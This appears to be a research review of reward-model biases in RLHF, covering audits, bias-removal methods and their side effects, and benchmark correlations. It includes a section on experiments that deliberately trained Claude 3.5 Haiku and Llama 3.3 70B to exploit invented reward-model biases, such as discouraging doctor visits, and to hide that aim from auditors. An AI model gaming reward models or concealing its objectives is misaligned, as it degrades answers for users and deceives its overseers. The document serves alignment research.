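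Zang and colleagues, however, did train policies. They ran PPO twice with each of ten reward models, five with low measured risk and five with high, starting from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. One run used clean data. The other used altered prompts and steered the policy toward altered styles of response. GPT-4o then compared the two policies on 100 prompts, with instructions to ignore style. The higher a reward model's measured risk, the worse its policy from the altered run did against its policy from the clean run (rank correlation −0.88).

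This is evidence that the audit measures something relevant to training, but the claim that it predicts downstream performance needs qualifying. Ten reward models are a small sample, and choosing them from the two ends of the risk scale makes a strong correlation easier to obtain. The outcome is also relative, so a reward model that produced two equally poor policies could appear robust. A win rate doesn't identify any habit the policies picked up, so a developer would learn that training might go badly but not what to look for.

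### Training a model to explain the scores

Wang and colleagues' search is expensive to repeat, and they limited their experiments to Skywork's V2 family because of the cost of calls to the judge. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small language model to explain a reward model's choices without a new search each time. Given a prompt, two responses and which one scored higher, the model outputs specific behaviors that might account for the difference.

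The small model first learns to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o. It then writes its own explanations for new pairs, which are tested using the reward model. Suppose an explanation attributes the higher score to restating the user's situation. GPT-5.4 mini adds such a restatement to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the first edit raises the reward and the second lowers it. DPO then trains the small model to prefer explanations that passed to those that failed.

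He and colleagues tested the trained explainers on three reward models, with 300 new pairs for each. Depending on the reward model and explainer size, 38% to 48% of the explainers' statements passed in both directions, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o. If every edit were equally likely to raise or lower the reward, about 25% would pass by chance. The training helps, but more than half of the explanations still fail.

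To find biases, He and colleagues collected explanations for 50 pairs scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B and kept the recurring ones that seemed unrelated to quality. They ended up with six:

- padding
- polished, expert-sounding language
- repeating the user's context
- adding topics nobody asked about
- decisive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty, such as "80–90% confidence"

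The last two look contradictory, but a reward model could favor both if it responds to anything that sounds authoritative.

Most of the list is familiar, even though the explainer can describe a bias in its own words. This may be partly because He and colleagues trained it on data that included collections of known reward hacks, among them the pairs from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*.

He and colleagues used the discovered biases to retrain the reward models, adding each bias to losing responses so that the models would stop rewarding it. RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on a test of resistance to reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised accuracy to 76.2%, so about 70% of the gain didn't depend on knowing the biases. He and colleagues didn't train a policy against any of the reward models, before or after the correction.

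### Preferences inherited from the base model

A reward model can also have preferences that no judge would call mistakes. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found some by scoring every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a possible answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This method doesn't require sampling answers or proposing traits to test, but it works only for very short answers.

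They tested ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, with 54 versions of the question. They summarized the rankings using word lists from psychology for two broad values, agency (individual achievement and freedom) and communion (relationships and care). Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for versions about the worst thing ever. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based reward models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based ones had an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

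The same difference appeared in the underlying language models, including versions that had only been pretrained. To compare two models, Christian and colleagues treated one as if it were an optimized version of the other, so that the log-ratio of their probabilities serves as the reward, as in DPO. They weighted this log-ratio by each token's probability to keep tokens that neither model would ever produce from dominating the ranking. In the implied reward for turning a small Gemma model into a small Llama model, "Freedom" ranked first out of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" ranked second to last, just above the asterisks that begin bold text. "Freedom" ranked above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models they compared.

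Christian and colleagues tested whether preference data would erase the difference by training their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data with identical settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early in training, then stopped closing about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 pairs from another dataset to bring the two close together, and both still differed from a reward model built on Qwen. A developer who inspected only the preference data would miss these preferences, because the same data produced reward models with different values.

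The search by Wang and colleagues would probably miss them too. They count something as a bias only if an LLM judge objects to it, and a judge is unlikely to object to "freedom" or "love".

Christian and colleagues write that the differences will show up in policies trained against these reward models, but they didn't train any. They argue from the highest-scoring tokens, and a policy's answers also depend on the model it was trained from. A Gemma policy trained against a Llama-based reward model might therefore keep answering "Love", while a Llama policy would start out closer to the answer the reward model scores highest.

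## What happens to the policy when one measured bias is removed

A developer who finds an unwanted preference in a reward model will usually want to remove it before training a policy. Removing it also tests whether inspecting the reward model can predict the policy's behavior. If the preference would have caused a habit, a policy trained without it should not develop that habit, and its other behavior should stay the same or improve. Most studies of such repairs check only the reward model. A few have also examined the policy's answers, with mixed results.

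### Subtracting a direction

*One Bias After Another* measured hedging penalties and also tried to remove biases without retraining the reward model. Just before a reward model outputs its score, it represents the whole prompt and response as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state h. The method averages the hidden states of responses that have a trait and subtracts the average for responses that lack it. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a vector p that points toward the trait. For hedging, the two sets of responses differed only in the hedging phrase.

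They then took every hidden state and removed the part that lies along p:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

Setting α = 1 removes the hidden state's entire component along p. Many reward models compute the score as a weighted sum of the hidden state, r = w·h. In these models, the correction changes the score by −α(w·p)(p·h), where p·h measures how strongly the response shows the trait and w·p is the reward per unit of the trait. If w·p is zero, the reward model represents the trait without rewarding it, and the correction leaves the score unchanged.

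The correction worked well for hedging. In the four recent reward models, putting a hedge before the correct answer had reduced accuracy by 23 to 31 points, and the correction brought this effect to within 2 points of zero. The remaining preference also became more sensible. Skywork-Llama-8B had favored the direct version of a correct answer almost every time. After the correction, it did so 65.4% of the time on MMLU questions it ranked correctly and 33.7% of the time on those it ranked wrongly. The reward model evidently had some information about whether it was right, but the penalty for hedging had masked it.

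To study length bias, the researchers used grade-school math problems because they could lengthen a solution without changing whether it was correct. Correct solutions averaged 171 words, wrong ones 184, and verbose rewrites of the correct ones 477. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one, before and after the correction.

| | Ordinary correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
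|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones and favored the verbose version. The newer reward models penalized verbosity. Their developers had curated the training data to remove length bias, and they seem to have overcorrected on these problems.

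The same newer models still favored longer answers on the broader range of prompts in RewardBench 2, and the correction learned from math problems strengthened that preference. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the rank correlation between length and reward rose from 0.37 to 0.44. The researchers regard this as a partial reversal of the overcorrection, but a developer who wanted the reward model to depend less on length in ordinary conversation could just as reasonably say the correction made the model worse.

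The correction also reduced position bias, the tendency to score an answer differently depending on its position in a list of options. DeBERTa improved most. On multiple-choice math questions, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, while Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 7.6.

None of this cost much accuracy. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% when the researchers removed several directions at once, and no reward model lost more than 2 points. (Their formal test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, which is generous.)

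However, a reward model's accuracy can stay the same while its rewards change in a way that affects training. With the directions removed, Skywork-Qwen-8B kept its accuracy of 85.4%, but the average reward difference between preferred and rejected answers fell from 10.7 to 5.5. In KL-penalized training, halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β. A policy trained against the corrected model could therefore seem less biased partly because the reward was weaker relative to the KL penalty. GRPO would mostly cancel this effect.

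### Agreement resists the correction

The method failed for sycophancy. The researchers added a user's suggestion to each question and measured how often a wrong suggestion switched the reward model from a correct choice to a wrong one, and how often a correct suggestion switched it from a wrong choice to a correct one. A good bias correction would lower only the first rate.

Subtracting the direction for agreement usually lowered both the rate of giving way to wrong suggestions and the rate of benefiting from correct ones. On MMLU, AllenAI-Llama-8B gave way less often after the correction (36.2%, down from 50.0%), but it also benefited much less often (37.2%, down from 82.6%). On the math questions, it gave way more often after the correction (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and benefited much less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

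A likely reason is that the hidden state represents agreement with a user who is right in much the same way as agreement with one who is wrong. Classifiers trained to tell the two apart had AUCs of 0.49 to 0.77 across the five reward models, compared with 0.81 to 1.00 for the corresponding hedging classifiers. More careful labels, like those of Papadatos and Freedman, can help only to the extent that the reward model represents the difference.

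The researchers also describe a bias toward the style of particular language models. They measured how probable each response was under one model compared with nine others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1, but all five reward models gave higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. Because these are natural responses, those that resemble Qwen's may simply be better. The researchers expect a single direction to be of little use because style is closely linked to content.

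### A length penalty that changed confidence

Lamparth and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *One Bias After Another*, followed a change in the reward through to a policy. In some of their GRPO runs against Skywork-Llama-8B, they subtracted a length penalty from the reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens in } y}{100}, \qquad \lambda \in \{0, 4, 8\}$$

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
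|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| AUC of confidence as a guide to correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The penalty changed the policy's confidence and its accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks factual questions that the policy answers in its own words. Without the penalty, both stayed at their starting levels. With it, accuracy did not change on MMLU, where the policy only has to choose an option, and the policy did not give in to users significantly more often.

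Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias redirects the optimization pressure to another. In their explanation, a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging adds words, and reward models already favor answers without it.

The covariance formula suggests that the reward model's preference may not be necessary. Let ℓ be length in hundreds of tokens and c the confidence of a response. Under weak pressure, subtracting λℓ from the reward changes average confidence by

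$$-\beta\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(c,\ell)$$

If the base policy's shorter answers tend to be more confident, the covariance is negative, and a length penalty raises confidence however the reward model scores hedging. Repeating the runs with the hedging direction removed from Skywork-Llama-8B would help separate the two explanations. If confidence still rose as much, the shorter answers alone would probably explain the increase.

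The loss of accuracy is much larger than the rise in confidence, and one need not have caused the other. The MMLU score stayed stable, so the policy had probably not lost factual knowledge. Accuracy may have fallen because the policy answered open-ended questions too briefly to work its way to the right answer.

Lamparth and colleagues also chose the penalty's strength by hand instead of estimating how much reward Skywork-Llama-8B gives for length, so the penalty didn't correct a measured bias. This reward model already penalized verbose solutions to math problems, and in a separate test the within-prompt correlation between its scores and length was only 0.13. A penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens may have been far more than was needed to cancel any preference for length. The runs show that suppressing one trait can change others, but an accurately sized correction might have done less harm.

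### What audit scores can't certify

Lamparth and colleagues prove that, in general, tests of the corrected reward model cannot catch the problem before training if they use a fixed set of prompts and responses, as RewardBench 2 does. They call the source of those responses the audit distribution. The policy-induced distribution consists of the responses that the optimized policy writes.

In an invented example, every answer is long or short, confident or hedged, and correct or wrong. The reward model gives one point each for length, confidence and correctness, but the developer wants to reward only correctness. The audit set has equal numbers of all eight kinds of answer. When one answer in a pair is correct and the other is wrong, the reward model picks the correct one 81% of the time, counting ties as half. Removing the point for length raises this to 88%, and length no longer affects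 the score, so the repair looks completely successful on the audit set.

Suppose the developer trains at β = 1 from one of three base policies. In all three, half of the answers are long, half are confident and half are correct, but the correlations among these traits differ between the policies. Each cell gives the trained policy's rate with the original reward model, then with the repaired one.

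| In the base policy, short answers are | Long | Confident | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct more often than long ones (60% against 40%) | 69% → 45% | 73% → 73% | 69% → 73% |
| confident more often (70% against 30%) but correct less often (40% against 60%) | 69% → 45% | 64% → 72% | 75% → 72% |
| correct less often (40% against 60%) | 77% → 55% | 73% → 73% | 77% → 73% |

The repair works as intended in the top row. In the middle row, answers become more confident as they get shorter, and accuracy falls. In the bottom row, no other bias grows, but removing the length bonus does harm because the bonus had been steering the policy toward answers that were more often correct. Lamparth and colleagues call this last outcome overcorrection.

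The reward model, the repair and the audit set are the same in every row, so any score the developer computes from them must be the same, even if it also uses the true quality of every audited answer. More audit tests can't help, because the missing information is how the traits correlate in the base policy.

Lamparth and colleagues prove their version of this result with continuous traits and four base policies. In the fourth outcome, quality improves but another unwanted trait also grows. Their theorem assumes single-turn conversations, bounded rewards and a policy that reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective. It also allows the audit responses to come from somewhere other than the base policy, as they do in standard benchmarks. Because the result is an existence proof, it shows only that audit scores can't guarantee a successful repair. Successful repairs may still be common,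 and audit scores may still provide some evidence.

The choice of audit set can also change the correction. Real reward models rarely give a constant bonus per word, so an estimate of the bonus depends on the answers used to measure it. In one of the simulations by Lamparth and colleagues, shifting the average of the audited trait in the audit set flipped the sign of its estimated effect. With the same reward model and base policy, the correction lowered true quality when based on one audit set and raised it when based on the other.

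A second theorem shows that a developer can tell the outcomes apart using responses from the policy trained with the original reward and the one trained with the corrected reward, given a measure of true quality and a list of unwanted traits to track. This follows almost directly from the definitions of the outcomes, which are based on how quality and those traits change. The measure and the list are hard to supply in practice, because true quality is what the reward model was supposed to estimate, and a trait missing from the list can grow unnoticed.

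Lamparth and colleagues suggest testing a corrected reward model with best-of-N selection or a short training run, using at least two unrelated base policies. They also suggest that developers report how length, confidence, sycophancy and the scale of the rewards change each time.

### Published corrections under selection

They followed part of this advice in a best-of-64 test of two published methods. One fits a smooth curve to reward as a function of length and subtracts it, the correction that left most of the reward models favoring shorter answers to the same prompt. The other subtracts a direction and comes from *One Bias After Another*, which reports the results in detail. For each of 512 held-out AlpacaEval prompts, a small Llama model wrote 64 answers and each reward model picked one. The length-adjusted win rates compare the corrected reward model's picks with the original's.

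| | Win rate after subtracting a curve | Win rate after subtracting a direction |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Subtracting a direction did better on four of the five reward models. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, it nearly eliminated the measured bias, moving the within-prompt correlation with length from −0.06 to −0.01, but the selected answers got worse. A mismatch between audit and policy responses can't explain this, because the researchers measured the correlation on the same responses the reward model was choosing from. The correction presumably removed something useful along with the length bias, or strengthened another preference.

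On math problems, the average accuracy of the selected solutions was 62.1% with the original reward models, 61.2% after subtracting a curve, and 62.8% after subtracting the length direction. Most of the drop came from AllenAI-Llama-8B, whose accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Nearly all the gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. Subtracting the direction changed accuracy by 0.2 points or less for the newer reward models, which are the ones developers would use today.

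Quality fell in at least one setting in five of the 30 papers in Lamparth and colleagues' survey, although the evidence for two of these comes from the group's own retests. Another 12 measured an optimized policy's answers and reported an improvement, but did not track a stated list of other unwanted traits. The remaining 13 did not measure whether the policy's answers improved. By this standard, none of the 30 can rule out that a bias moved elsewhere. That isn't evidence that the corrections failed, and many of the papers appeared before anyone had proposed the standard.

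### Which traits are likely to move together

A length correction is most likely to affect traits that correlate with length in the policy's own answers, and sycophancy may be one of them. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses by eight language models to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged every poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behavior were on average 124.5 characters shorter than those that didn't (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0), after controlling for the model and the prompt. When the models only had to give a verdict, the difference was 15 characters and could have been due to chance.

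This makes sense, since telling people they were wrong usually takes more explanation than telling them they were right. The negative covariance means that a length penalty could make a policy more sycophantic, and that a length bonus could have been limiting sycophancy. But the responses come from finished models, with no length penalty applied. In the GRPO runs, the length penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy, but those runs measured whether the policy changed its answer under pressure from the user, not whether it endorsed what someone did. The prediction therefore remains open.

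Tracking known traits misses the ones nobody has listed. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) tries to detect exploits without specifying them in advance. It trains one policy, the Hacker, to find responses that score highly, and a second network, the Auditor, to distinguish exploits from responses that deserve their scores. Both kinds of response receive high rewards, so the Auditor uses the reward model's internal representations to tell them apart.

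Some of the Hacker's responses are good, so the training must label which ones are likely exploits. The method compares each one with a response that people preferred. The difference between preferred and rejected responses gives a local direction of preference inside the reward model. A Hacker response is labeled a likely exploit when it scores higher than the preferred response but differs from it in some other direction.

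This approach benefits from using responses that come from optimization against the reward, but it depends on the direction of preference being sound. If labelers tend to choose flattering answers, flattery lies partly along that direction, and the Auditor could accept an extremely flattering response. The approach seems better suited to finding ways of gaming the reward model than to finding labeling errors.

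### Forecasts for a reward model nobody has changed

The impossibility result is about certifying a repair, but the same reasoning limits forecasts from an unmodified reward model. In the three-policy example, the original reward model gives one point for confidence in every case. After training, 73% of answers are confident for two of the base policies and 64% for the third, whose confident answers tend to be short and so miss the length bonus.

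When traits are more strongly correlated, the policy can even move in the opposite direction from the measured preference. For example, a reward model might give 1 point per standard deviation of length and 0.3 per standard deviation of confidence. If the two have a correlation of −0.5 in the base policy, weak optimization changes average confidence by β(0.3 − 0.5), which is negative. The more confident response would score higher in every counterfactual pair, yet training would make the policy less confident. Without the length bonus, training would make it more confident, because only the 0.3 term would remain.

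Something similar may explain why Skywork-Llama-8B's dislike of hedging did not raise the policy's stated confidence. If longer answers earned more reward and were also less confident, the reward for length could have lowered confidence about as much as the dislike of hedging raised it, until the length penalty was added. Checking this would require the rewards, lengths and stated confidence of the starting policy's own answers.

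Those measurements are available before training, so the theorem limits forecasting much less than it limits certification. It rules out forecasts from a fixed audit set, but not forecasts from the base policy's own responses, scored with the reward the developer plans to use. In the three-policy example, a developer with enough of these responses could weight each one by e^(βr) and obtain every figure in the table without training anything. Doing this with and without a proposed correction would show which traits the correction would change.

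Predicting how a policy will change also requires less evidence than certifying a repair. A developer only has to measure confidence and reward to predict whether a policy will become more confident. For a repair, the developer must show that true quality improved and that no other unwanted trait grew, including traits nobody thought to measure.

The main limit on forecasting is how far training moves the policy. Reweighting works only if the sample contains the kinds of responses the trained policy will write, and the number of samples needed per prompt grows roughly as e raised to the KL divergence. About 20 samples might be enough at a divergence of 3, but a divergence of 10 would take about 22,000. Best-of-64 selection corresponds to a divergence of at most about 3.2, so even a thorough best-of-N test covers only fairly light optimization. A developer who plans to train much harder would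 have to pause during the run, sample from the current policy and measure the covariances again.

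## A model taught what reward models prefer

Forecasts based on the base policy's own responses assume that only the rewards a policy receives will change its behavior. But language models also learn from text about how developers train them, including research on reward-model biases. A policy that learned to do whatever reward models are said to prefer could pick up habits that its own reward model never favored. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) demonstrated this possibility by deliberately building such a policy from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller chat models.

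### Fifty-two invented biases

The researchers made up 52 errors that a reward model might make. Unlike the biases that Wang and colleagues found by automated search, these were all fictional. Examples include:

- Recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, whatever the dish.
- Python code scores higher if variable names are written likeThis, although the convention in Python is like_this.
- Answers about sports score higher if they ask which teams the user supports.
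- Answers about health score lower if they tell the user to see a doctor.

In the first stage of training, Haiku learned about these biases from a large set of documents written by a language model. The documents resembled blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts, and presented the biases as real.

The second stage taught Haiku to exploit 47 of the 52 biases. The researchers fine-tuned it on responses that exploited them, then rewarded it for doing the same during reinforcement learning. They held out the other five biases for testing.

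This stage was necessary because the documents alone did not make Haiku exploit the biases, as one of the researchers explained in the LessWrong discussion of *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

The resulting model readily disclosed its aim of getting high scores from reward models, so Anthropic also trained it to hide this aim, partly by teaching it that reward models penalize such disclosures. Four teams of researchers then investigated the model in an auditing game without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Three teams identified both the hidden aim and the 52 biases. The fourth team, the only one without access to the training data, failed.

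### Biases that training never rewarded

The trained model also exploited the five held-out biases. Anthropic concludes that it had learned a general aim of doing whatever it believes reward models rate highly. Chocolate in recipes has nothing to do with the style of variable names, and the only link between the 52 behaviors is that the model had read that reward models favor them. (Anthropic calls the aim "RM-sycophancy" because the model tries to please reward models as a sycophantic model tries to please users.)

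It makes sense that training would favor a general aim over 47 separate habits. Suppose each rewarded response strengthens both a specific habit, such as adding chocolate, and a general tendency to exploit whichever bias applies. If the 47 biases come up equally often, training strengthens the general tendency 47 times as often as any one habit. This could only happen if the model already had the general tendency to some degree, and the documents may have supplied it.

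However, the held-out test leaves another possibility open. All five biases appeared in the documents, so the model might have memorized them as a list and learned to act out everything on it. It would then show the held-out behaviors without having any aim that extended to biases outside that list.

Another test used biases that were not in the documents. The prompt contained several news articles, one of which revealed a preference, such as a liking for bullet points. The model had to answer a question about a different article. The preference belonged to a reward model in some versions and to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician, in the control versions. The controls were needed because a model might use bullet points simply after reading about them.

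During training, the rate at which Haiku followed a reward model's preference rose by 11 percentage points relative to the rate at which it followed someone else's. This is better evidence of a general aim than the held-out biases are, but the effect is modest given how much Haiku had been trained to exploit biases.

Anthropic also used sparse autoencoders to examine the model's internal features. While the model wrote a recipe that inappropriately included chocolate, features related to reward-model biases were active alongside features about cooking. Switching the bias features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. So, at least for this behavior, the model was using what it had learned about reward models, not just following a habit of adding chocolate to food.

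### The same experiment on Llama

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model. It used the same documents but replaced the second stage with DPO.

For each prompt, the researchers sampled six responses from the model that had read the documents. For four of them, they gave the model a system prompt telling it to maximize its reward-model score, along with the opening line of a plan to exploit the biases. For the other two, they gave it neither. An LLM judge then counted how many of the applicable biases each response exploited, and this count served as the reward. The researchers removed the planning text and used DPO to train the model to prefer the two highest-scoring responses to the two lowest-scoring ones.

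Sheshadri and colleagues removed every example in which the judge found that one of the five held-out biases applied or appeared, so the reward could not directly teach those biases. To test the model, they had Claude write 100 prompts for each of ten biases, five trained and five held out. The prompts were meant to make exploiting the bias obviously inappropriate. Examples include a request for a hummus recipe and a question from someone who had been vomiting blood for two days.

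DPO increased exploitation of both the trained and the held-out biases compared with the same model before DPO, which had read about all the biases but had not been trained to exploit them. This control is important for biases such as never recommending a doctor, because an answer can appear to exploit them just by leaving something out.

| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Biases trained and held out | 47 and 5 | 46 and 5 |
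| Method after the documents | fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | DPO |
| Exploits held-out biases | yes | yes, more than before DPO |
| Extra tendency to follow new preferences if they belong to a reward model | grew by 11 points | grew slightly, within the margin of error |
| Reveals the biases when writing the user's messages | 1.2% of samples | almost never |
| Reveals them when continuing a text about the assistant | 11.4% of samples | almost never |

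(The 52nd bias is probably the supposed penalty for admitting that flaws in RLHF affect a model's behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the Llama model on that one separately, in the stage that taught concealment.)

The most important difference is in the fourth row. The Llama model exploited biases it had read about during training, but there is little evidence that it would exploit new ones. It may have learned the listed biases more than a general aim of exploiting whatever reward models prefer. Since the two models differed in size, developer and training method, the comparison can't show why only Haiku clearly passed this test.

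Sheshadri and colleagues found a possible common mechanism inside the Llama model. One sparse-autoencoder feature was active when the model gave a country's population in parentheses, added needless decimal places, recommended films or encouraged people to vote. It was also active on the training documents that described the biases. But in the original Llama model, the same feature responded mostly to technical and scientific text. The evidence is also only a correlation, unlike Anthropic's test, which switched features on and off.

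The training method also mattered. When Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned the model to imitate only the high-scoring responses, it exploited the trained biases more than before but the held-out ones less. They suggest that their filter missed some examples in which a held-out bias applied but the response didn't exploit it. This is plausible, because the judge that checked whether a bias applied had instructions both to "be inclusive" and to "be conservative".

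Imitating those examples would have taught the model not to exploit the held-out biases. DPO, however, learns only from differences between two responses, so it learns nothing about a held-out bias that neither exploits. The winning response still exploits more of the other biases than the losing one, which could teach the model to exploit biases in general. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation but did not test it by improving the filter.

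Two methods that used the same high-scoring responses moved the held-out biases in opposite directions, so a list of the biases in the training responses isn't enough for a developer to predict how far a habit will spread.

### What an inspection of the reward model would miss

Suppose a developer's reward model favors long answers and bold text but is neutral about flattery. The policy was trained on text saying that reward models tend to favor all three. If rewards for length and bold text strengthen a general aim of producing what reward models favor, the policy may start to flatter users as well. Counterfactual pairs would correctly show that the reward model has no preference for flattery, and the reward gap on the base policy's responses could also be zero.

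The covariance formula shows what is missing. For a trait g to which the reward is unrelated, it predicts a change of β Cov(g, r) = 0. But let b(x, y) be the score that a typical reward model would give a response, according to what the policy has read. A policy that has fully acquired the aim acts as if it had been optimized for b, so under weak pressure the trait changes by roughly

$$\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, b)$$

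where γ is the strength of the aim. Inspecting the reward model tells the developer about r but nothing about b or γ.

Here, rewarding some habits produces others that nobody rewarded under any prompt. This differs from the spread of goblin mentions in ChatGPT, where OpenAI rewarded a single habit under some prompts and it also appeared under others.

The actual reward would limit the effect in some cases. If a policy added chocolate to omelettes during training and its reward model scored those recipes lower, training would discourage the habit. The policy's beliefs about reward models matter most for behaviors that don't change the reward and for kinds of prompts left out of training. The held-out biases belonged to the second group, insofar as the filtering worked.

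A developer could roughly estimate b before training by borrowing a step from the Llama experiment. The developer would tell the base policy to maximize its reward-model score, then compare its answers with those it gives without the instruction. Any trait that became more common would be worth watching for during training, even if the actual reward model didn't favor it. The comparison would suggest which habits a general aim of maximizing the score might produce, but not whether the policy would acquire that aim.

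### A model built to have the aim

These researchers set out to create a model with this aim, so their success is weak evidence of how often one would develop by accident. Several features of the experiments also made the outcome more likely than it would be in ordinary training.

The first is the concentrated exposure to documents about the biases. When Haiku generated text from an empty prompt, 2.4% of the results revealed information about the biases. The researcher in the LessWrong discussion of *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* calls this an artifact of the training and expects the rate would have been about zero if the documents had been part of ordinary pretraining. The documents also described AI systems exploiting the biases, which gave Haiku an example to follow.

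The rewards also matched what the models had read about every trained bias. Real rewards would be less consistent. Reward models differ in how they score emojis, for example, so a policy that had read about a preference for emojis could lose reward by adding them. This inconsistency should make a general aim based on such reading less useful.

In the Llama experiment, the preferred responses probably came mostly from the four samples in which the model was told to maximize its score. DPO then taught the model to write similar responses without those instructions. Maximizing the score was therefore part of how the data was generated, even though the final responses didn't mention it. The original experiment also used a system prompt to generate its fine-tuning examples.

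This weakens one LessWrong reader's argument that Haiku had come to pursue reward "without ever being instructed to maximize reward", and that other models might do the same after learning to game a real reward. Another reader replied that a model trained on human writing can pursue reward if it is smart enough and knows enough about reward. Both claims may be true, but neither experiment tests them on a policy that came to pursue reward on its own. Plain imitation failed in the Llama experiment, which does show that copying responses written under such instructions isn't always enough to spread the behavior to held-out biases.

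However, at least one condition for the aim, knowledge of the biases, is easy to meet. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, which discusses a related experiment, argues that documents about reward hacking could easily end up in pretraining data and may already have done so. Research on real reward-model biases is also public, so a new language model may well learn about some of them. But knowing about the biases was not enough to change Haiku's behavior, and the presence of this information in ordinary training data doesn't show that ordinary rewards would turn it into an aim.

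Sheshadri and colleagues consider their model realistic partly because policies already exploit reward-model biases, as in sycophancy. This supports the claim that exploitation is common, but a policy can become sycophantic without learning anything about reward models, simply because sycophantic answers earned more reward.

To find out how often the general aim develops, researchers would have to look for it in policies not trained to have it. They could choose traits that reward models favor according to published research, but that the policy's own reward model doesn't favor, and check whether those traits become more common during training. Comparing the results with those of a second policy, trained the same way but without that research in its pretraining data, would show whether the research caused any increase.

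## Reward-model benchmark scores as forecasts of the trained policy

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark such as RewardBench. The score is usually accuracy, meaning how often the reward model ranks the best answer highest. Developers who choose this way are predicting that a more accurate reward model will produce a better policy.

Researchers can test whether benchmark scores predict how a trained policy turns out by training a policy with each of several reward models, under the same settings, and correlating the scores with the policies' results. Most evidence on individual biases comes from one reward model at a time. If the reward model favors long answers and its policy becomes wordy, something else in the training could be responsible. A correlation across many reward models makes such alternative explanations less likely.

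At least five studies report such correlations for overall quality. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) made ten reward models by randomly flipping different shares of the labels in one dataset, then treated each in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) trained policies with nine public reward models and had Chatbot Arena visitors vote on the answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) used 113 reward models to select answers and 17 to train policies. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) studied reward models that differed in how widely their scores were spread. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) studied reward models that explain their choices.

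| | Reward models | Method | Outcome | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen, Lou and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-N | Simulated true reward | 0.75 |
| | 10 | PPO | Simulated true reward | 0.64 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Votes by Arena users | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven capability and chat tests | 0.87 |
| | 17 | PPO | Nine capability and chat tests | Low |
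| Razin and colleagues | 6 | RLOO | Early gain in simulated true reward | −0.51 to −0.28 |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | PPO | Eight capability and chat tests | 0.22 to 0.38 |

(RLOO is a simpler relative of PPO. It compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt.)

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, and the other contains answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. To find out which measurements predict the outcome of training, they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. They ranked the responses with each reward model, then paired the top response to each prompt, as the preferred one, with a lower-ranked response. They used DPO to train a separate policy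 on each reward model's pairs. Arena users then compared the policies without knowing which was which.

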